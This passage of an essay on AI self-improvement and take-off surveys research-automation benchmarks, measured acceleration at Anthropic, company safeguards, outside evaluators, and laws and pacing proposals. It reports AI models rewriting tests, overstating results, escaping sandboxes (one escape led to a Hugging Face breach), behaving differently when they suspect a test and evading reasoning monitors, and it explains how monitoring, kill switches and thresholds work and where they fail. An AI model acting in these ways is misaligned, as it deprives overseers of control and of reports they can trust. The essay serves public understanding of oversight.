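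The horizon applies to tasks whose results a computer can check, where reinforcement learning works best. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which research is worth doing requires similar judgements.

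A 27-hour horizon is also less impressive in practice than it sounds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. He arrived at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The benchmark estimates he cites for the same reliability are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap is because METR's testers were skilled but often unfamiliar with the task, and an expert in the field might have needed a tenth of the time.

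Reliability matters a great deal for AI to do research without supervision. A project of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only an 11% chance of succeeding unless the AI notices its own mistakes.

Naam also argues that real-world performance is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores. OpenAI's figures make scepticism about the trend harder to sustain. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the success rate was about 11 percentage points lower on tasks twice as long. At that rate, the agents would have succeeded 23% of the time on tasks about four times as long as in March. A fourfold increase in seven months is a doubling every three and a half months, almost the same as METR's figure. This calculation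 is rough, and Naam's may still be right for 80% reliability. AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time may be improving faster than its ability to complete short ones reliably.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

Recent tests of AI on research itself have produced very different results.

| Test | What AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, October 2026 | Choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight research tasks | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt |
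| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Invent a training method as good as a recent human one | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026 | Carry out two unpublished research projects | The original researchers rejected both results |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiment to run next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, ran them. Compared with the best attempt at each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute to do as well. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only write code while people do the thinking, but the test covers just eight tasks, and people chose the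 research problems.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a harder test. The models had to invent a new way of training AI, which was compared with a recent human method they had never seen. Given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

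The test is somewhat unfair to AI. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers who set out to invent a training method in the same week would presumably have failed too. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to people who did not know the answer. The test is still a useful warning, because a take-off would need AI to make such discoveries regularly.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who knew the problems best did not accept either result. Two questions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and better models have come out since July, but the failure matches METR's finding on the design of new tests. AI can now take a project to a finished paper more easily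 than it can judge whether the paper is good.

These results may differ because AI is strongest where it gets quick, clear feedback. Much of AI research offers such feedback, since researchers can measure whether a training method lowers the error. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% on those that involved launching them and 25% on those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

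### How much AI has already sped up its own development

Tests on selected tasks don't measure how much faster a whole company makes progress. METR therefore spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

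The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and the index of progress relies on tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the time, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the increase.

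I think a real acceleration is the most likely explanation, but I would treat "twice as fast" as a rough estimate. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, before the assessment, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

People still run the research at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but they fit the compute example above surprisingly well, since 12 times as much thinking on the same compute would make research 1.85 times as fast. If this fit is not a coincidence, a shortage of compute is already holding Anthropic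 back, and even much better AI would add little more speed. However, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

A doubling of speed also doesn't mean that the process can sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, improvement would gradually slow if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Each extra point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, so each point must make AI research about 15% more productive to keep up the pace. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%.

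The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and could easily be wrong by enough to matter. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so part of the recent progress may come from using more compute to run agents rather than from better agents. If the gain per point passes 15%, AI progress would begin to accelerate by itself, though the earlier table suggests the acceleration could be quite slow at first.

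### What experts expect

Expert opinion has moved towards an early take-off, but experts still disagree widely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). A takeover could happen without a take-off, but it would be much more likely after one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more.

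The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than their dates suggest. AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028, as Patel expects, and still need another decade to automate plumbing and surgery. The main disagreement is over whether success in mathematics will carry over to research whose results are slower and harder to check. AI research lies between the two. A computer can score a new model within hours, but choosing which of a thousand ideas to test with a month of expensive compute takes judgement. Patel's argument is strong for work that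 can be scored quickly, but the failures in tests by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to doubt it for work that requires judgement.

Even Erdil's 20% is much higher than what AI researchers expected in 2016. Their answers to a survey that year imply roughly a 1% chance of a very fast take-off by about 2027. The definitions and dates differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Suntzu wrote in February 2016 that a hard take-off was no great concern for the next ten years. Those ten years are over, and no hard take-off has happened. A take-off would be timed from the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they still can't. As a prediction of events, Suntzu's claim was correct, and it is the most accurate of the essay's three predictions.

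The ten-year prediction was much worse as advice about when to start worrying. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic began around October 2025, four months before the ten years were up, and safeguards have to be ready before a take-off starts. If a new generation of AI arrives every few weeks, nobody will have time to test one properly before it begins work on the next.

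## Safeguards inside AI companies against a hard take-off

AI companies can try to slow a take-off so that people have time to respond, and they can try to make sure that the systems it produces are aligned. Either effort can succeed without the other. Even a perfectly aligned AI could put millions of people out of work before any parliament met to discuss it, if it improved a thousandfold in a month. If the same improvement took ten years, a misaligned AI might use that time to win people's trust.

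Most safeguards inside the companies are for alignment. Training is meant to make a model behave as intended, tests and monitoring check whether the training worked, and containment limits the damage if it didn't. Only thresholds and pauses can slow a take-off much, though any safeguard that takes time or compute slows it a little. For example, OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

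### Training and testing for alignment

To align a model, a developer writes down how it should behave and rewards it during training for answers and actions that fit that description. People or other models grade the results, and they can reward only what they detect. A model asked to repair a faulty program may therefore earn the same reward if it instead rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes.

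Even rare cheating is a problem if AI does research without supervision. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks, independently each time, has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At a 4% rate, the chance is over 98%. In a take-off, one faked result on a safety test could affect every later model.

Anthropic tests whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It deliberately weakened one and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

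That apparently rapid progress may not carry over to real use, because Mythos 5.2 and its public twin, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose a model escapes 31% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, it will score 3.1% on the tests but still escape 31% of the time in real use. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the score alone can't rule it out. Anthropic accepts that test awareness makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into what happens inside its models.

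Other companies have the same problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November, reports more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Monitoring and containment at OpenAI

OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore depends heavily on containing and monitoring its models. Two incidents in 2026 tested how well it could do both.

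In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their sandbox and, more than 30 hours later, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring. Classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every token, and other models investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a likely serious breach is a false alarm.

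Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert about half an hour after the escape. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had designed the system with that incident in mind.

An incident in September was a fairer test. A research model used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had set a limit of half an hour in August.

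OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws that would let them escape and reach the internet, but no easy way to do so while hiding their activity from the monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

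In November it announced Control Room, a central system that must authorise every research job's requests for model output. The output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, whatever the job's own software does. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) adds that all output stops if Control Room itself fails. Every research job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.

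Control Room fixes the failure to stop, but a person or system still has to notice the problem. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in 2026 and found several gaps, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every gap affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups have not verified the repairs.

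The eleven-day pause in September did little to slow AI progress, because METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and eleven days is only a tenth of that. But the pause gave OpenAI time to repair its containment, and it showed that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice when the danger is concrete.

### Whether crossing a threshold means stopping

A company can also decide in advance when it would stop development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but only OpenAI has promised to stop if it reaches its threshold.

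OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two signs that AI self-improvement has become "Critical". One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is that, for several months, new generations of models take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard.

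*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both signs come too late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would already equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. The essay proposes a halt once METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. If that means two working months, the current trend would reach it around the end of 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

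OpenAI has already had to apply the Critical threshold to hacking. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might have passed this threshold without halting. In August OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached it, and slowed some of its work. On 1 September it confirmed the finding in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The threshold therefore led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but no long halt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds.

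Anthropic used to promise to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now says the threshold is reached when AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly largely because of automated research.

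Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to work towards public goals on security, monitoring and testing, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". It must also get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of a risk report. It promises to delay development as needed if it clearly has the lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race with a careless rival, though Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

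Anthropic reached the threshold in November, though the policy did not require it to stop. How it reached the threshold shows how much room there is for interpretation. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate (range 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that 32 of 100 recalculations gave a factor of two or more. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects from future models. It added that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

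The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and a higher one for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a competitive cost. DeepMind would respond with tighter security and a safety case before large-scale use, including use inside the company. It does not promise to halt training automatically.

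### What outside evaluators can and cannot do

In August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also questioned the report's methodology, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

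This is a poor basis for confidence during a take-off. If the models are safe because they can't do much harm, they become less safe with every gain in ability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also faulted Anthropic's February report, arguing that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

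Anthropic showed METR unpublished material, some of which made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

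Redactions have affected some of METR's reports much more than others. METR also ran a pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from METR's November report on Anthropic's accelerating research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The cuts are defensible, since publishing the evidence might itself speed up a take-off. McCandlish also said the study illustrates why Anthropic supports having outside evaluators embedded in the company.

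The evaluators can't stop a training run or a release, and they don't decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although its board and a separate trust must also approve if the case rests largely on rivals posing similar risks. Zvi reports that when METR's November report came out, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, having found that it had not crossed that threshold.

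### Whether people could stop a take-off in time

A review can prevent harm only if it ends before the system under review is obsolete. The table shows how much AI software would improve in the time each safeguard takes, if the software's quality doubled every six months or every week.

| Safeguard | Time needed | Improvement, six-month doubling | Improvement, weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room, after a decision to stop | 35 seconds | Almost none | Almost none |
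| OpenAI's shutdown by hand in September | 2.5 hours | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| Outside review of an Anthropic risk report | 30 days | 12% | About 20-fold |
| Shortest interval between Anthropic's risk reports | 3 months | 41% | About 8,000-fold |

A 30-day review is slow but useful if AI capabilities double every six months, but if they double every week, the reviewers would be commenting on a system about a twentieth as capable as the newest one. Even at today's pace, reviews have trouble keeping up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, whereas its risk reports come out every three to six months. Anthropic's policy does require a separate analysis within 30 days if the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those in its published analyses.

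If a take-off lasted only days, stopping it would have to be automatic. Control Room is fast enough, but OpenAI's monitors look for misbehaviour and security breaches, so a thousand agents could improve AI at enormous speed, exactly as instructed, without setting off an alarm. Thresholds are meant to detect such rapid progress, but they depend on months of measurements and a decision by executives.

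A company could make its approvals expire, so that stopping is the default. For example, a team of research agents might get permission to use a fixed amount of compute, after which Control Room would cut off their access unless people renewed the permission. A limit on compute would be harder to cheat than a limit on test scores. The agents would sometimes stand idle while people caught up, which is expensive, and managers in a hurry might renew every permission without reading anything.

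### Using AI to speed up safety work

Reviews could take less than 30 days if AI did most of the work. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The agents it used during the September pause found flaws in its systems within days, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.

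However, the company would be relying on the AI systems it has doubts about. A misaligned model could deliberately overlook a flaw in its successor or write a reassuring report. In its policy, Anthropic wants developers to consider the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments.

This objection is less serious when people can check the AI's answer for themselves. If an agent reports a way out of a sandbox, staff can try it, but if it reports that there is none, they have to take its word or search again. AI can therefore be very useful for finding particular faults, even if nobody trusts it, but much less useful for certifying that a new model is aligned. Developers can have an older, better-understood model check a newer one, but the older model may miss what the newer one hides. They can also have several models look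 for each other's mistakes, though models with similar training may have the same faults.

AI may also speed up safety work less than other AI research, because developers can measure a model's programming ability far more easily than its intentions. If AI made capability research ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, developers would understand each new model less well than the last.

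Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Such oversight would also slow a take-off, because people would have to understand the research before it could go much further. A company that wanted to go faster would have to give up some of this oversight.

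## Laws and agreements to slow AI development

A company that insists on understanding each new model before it builds the next will fall behind companies that don't. One reckless developer may be enough to cause a hard take-off, so restraint by a single company offers limited protection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. A law or an agreement could bind all developers at once.

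### What the law requires now

Hardly any AI law explicitly lets officials stop a training run. Most rules require companies to disclose information, and the stronger ones apply once a company offers a model to customers.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Power over training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; the Commission can fine companies since August 2026 | None explicit, but it can order a model off the European market |
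| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None; disclosure only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None; disclosure only |
| US federal government | Voluntary commitments, plus export controls | None in AI law, but export controls have taken finished models offline |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | None explicit, but officials can block a public release |

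The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of these on paper. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But these duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company in San Francisco uses only for internal research, even though such a model could drive a take-off.

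California's SB 53 of September 2025 (Alston & Bird, 2026) comes closer to covering internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with over $500 million in revenue have the most duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise for the state the risks they see in using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which companies of that size can easily afford.

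New York's law is similar to California's. Developers will have to publish transparency reports before they deploy new frontier models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks. The main difference is a new office in New York's financial regulator that can make further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the state could tighten its requirements without passing a new law.

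The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before wider release (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026)). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models. The one large exception came ten days later, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and work with the government on future releases (The Straits Times' *US lifts export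 controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The episode shows that the US government can take a model offline quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major use of export controls on AI models instead of chips. But the order restricted access to finished models, so it did not slow the training of new ones.

In September Trump and senior executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole system, but the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

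China's main AI rules require companies to pass a security assessment and register any model that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. The rules exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. However, the Chinese state has other ways to stop a company, and could close a data centre without an AI law.

### Who could order a halt

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). That power could apply to a training run. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since been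 rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte, to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, circulated in October, limits more tightly who may intervene. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, who could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other official could suspend a model's development or use.

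A judge protects companies from a government that wants to punish an enemy or favour a friend. After the June order, OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to the government "picking the customers", and a commerce secretary with the power to suspend development could go further. But courts need evidence of an imminent threat, and there may be none when a research model is improving its successor exactly as instructed.

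### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want mechanisms for later use and do not call for a slowdown now.

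This modest request is hard to oppose. Inspection methods and secure chips take years to develop, so governments that don't start work on them until they want a slowdown won't be able to verify one. People who think a slowdown will never be necessary lose little by having the tools. But the letter leaves open who would decide to use the tools and on what evidence, and companies can keep racing in the meantime.

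Anthropic's Dario Amodei has gone further: he called for a slower pace in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a developer could not pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

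The newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build more capable ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which still lets the new model do safety and security work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend this delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety or security by January.

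The waiting period is attractive because it acts directly on the feedback loop. Hospitals could use a new model while its developer waited. A fixed wait also doesn't depend on anyone noticing a danger, and it would give evaluators the time they now lack.

The wait would be hard to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful as a researcher. The other principles would also be hard to enforce. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, expects companies to be able to game risk reports and tests unless the law gives somebody real power to reject them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote a safety framework for SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually uses.

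### How much time a 90-day wait would buy

Suppose AI software doubles in quality four times, with the doublings taking 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Each doubling produces a new model, which then does the research for the next. Without waits, the series takes 22.5 months. A 90-day wait in each of the three gaps between doublings would add about nine months if capability research stopped completely during the waits.

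Work can continue during the wait because the rule restricts only the new model. If the previous model keeps working at its old speed, it completes a quarter of the second doubling during the first wait. The new model then does the rest in 4.5 months, so the second doubling takes 7.5 months instead of nine.

| | No wait | Wait, research stops | Wait, previous model carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
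| Second | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| All four | 22.5 | 31.5 | 27 |
| First ten, if the pattern continues | 24 | 51 | 32 |

The waiting period matters most when AI is improving fastest. It lengthens the second doubling by at most half but can triple the fourth. If research stops during the wait, no later doubling can take less than three months, and the last five of ten doublings take almost 16 months instead of about three weeks, which would turn a hard take-off into a soft one. If the previous model continues the research, the last five take less than four months, because several generations can be in their waiting periods at once while slightly older models design the next ones. A waiting period therefore also needs a limit on how many new models a developer can train during it.

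In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An extra year would require four full waits with no research, and two years would require eight. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only six weeks to the series of four. Häggström (2026) makes a similar calculation with six generations in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gets 84 days, and considers the promise almost worthless.

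A developer that waits could be overtaken by a rival that does not. A rival six months behind, on the same schedule but without waits, would finish the fourth doubling after 28.5 months, three months before the developer that waited. A rival a year behind would finish three months after it, and the break-even point is a lead of nine months. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. 90-day waits could therefore use up the whole lead within four generations. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them is likely to adopt such waits alone.

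### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

American companies could agree among themselves to wait, but antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed his call. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press.

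The subscribers will need to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one. Each company is free to slow down for its own reasons, and they are all free to ask Congress for a law. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep rivals from meeting to set limits on training. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A statute that made every company slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with each other.

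The second lawsuit asks for the opposite, a block on further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other non-profit groups filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger. But a judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and supervise the halt for years, under laws meant for things like misleading advertising. An order would also bind only the five defendants.

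### A general pause or ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary defines it as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate people, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The first half of this definition is a problem because AI already exceeds human performance in some fields, so the bill would have to specify in how many fields a system must reach human performance before the ban applies.

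The argument for a pause is that slowing the race does not change its outcome. OpenAI has said it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. If nobody learns how during a few 90-day waits, the waits only postpone the disaster. Häggström compares Amodei's plan to driving a little slower in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks a company in that position should stop even if its rivals don't. The weakest-link calculation weakens his argument, because a company that stops removes only its own share of the risk. He could reply that a leading company's sudden halt would alarm governments into acting, which is possible but hard to predict.

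Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are very large, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if China joined a pause. In June, two senior people at his company had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026)). Zvi wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

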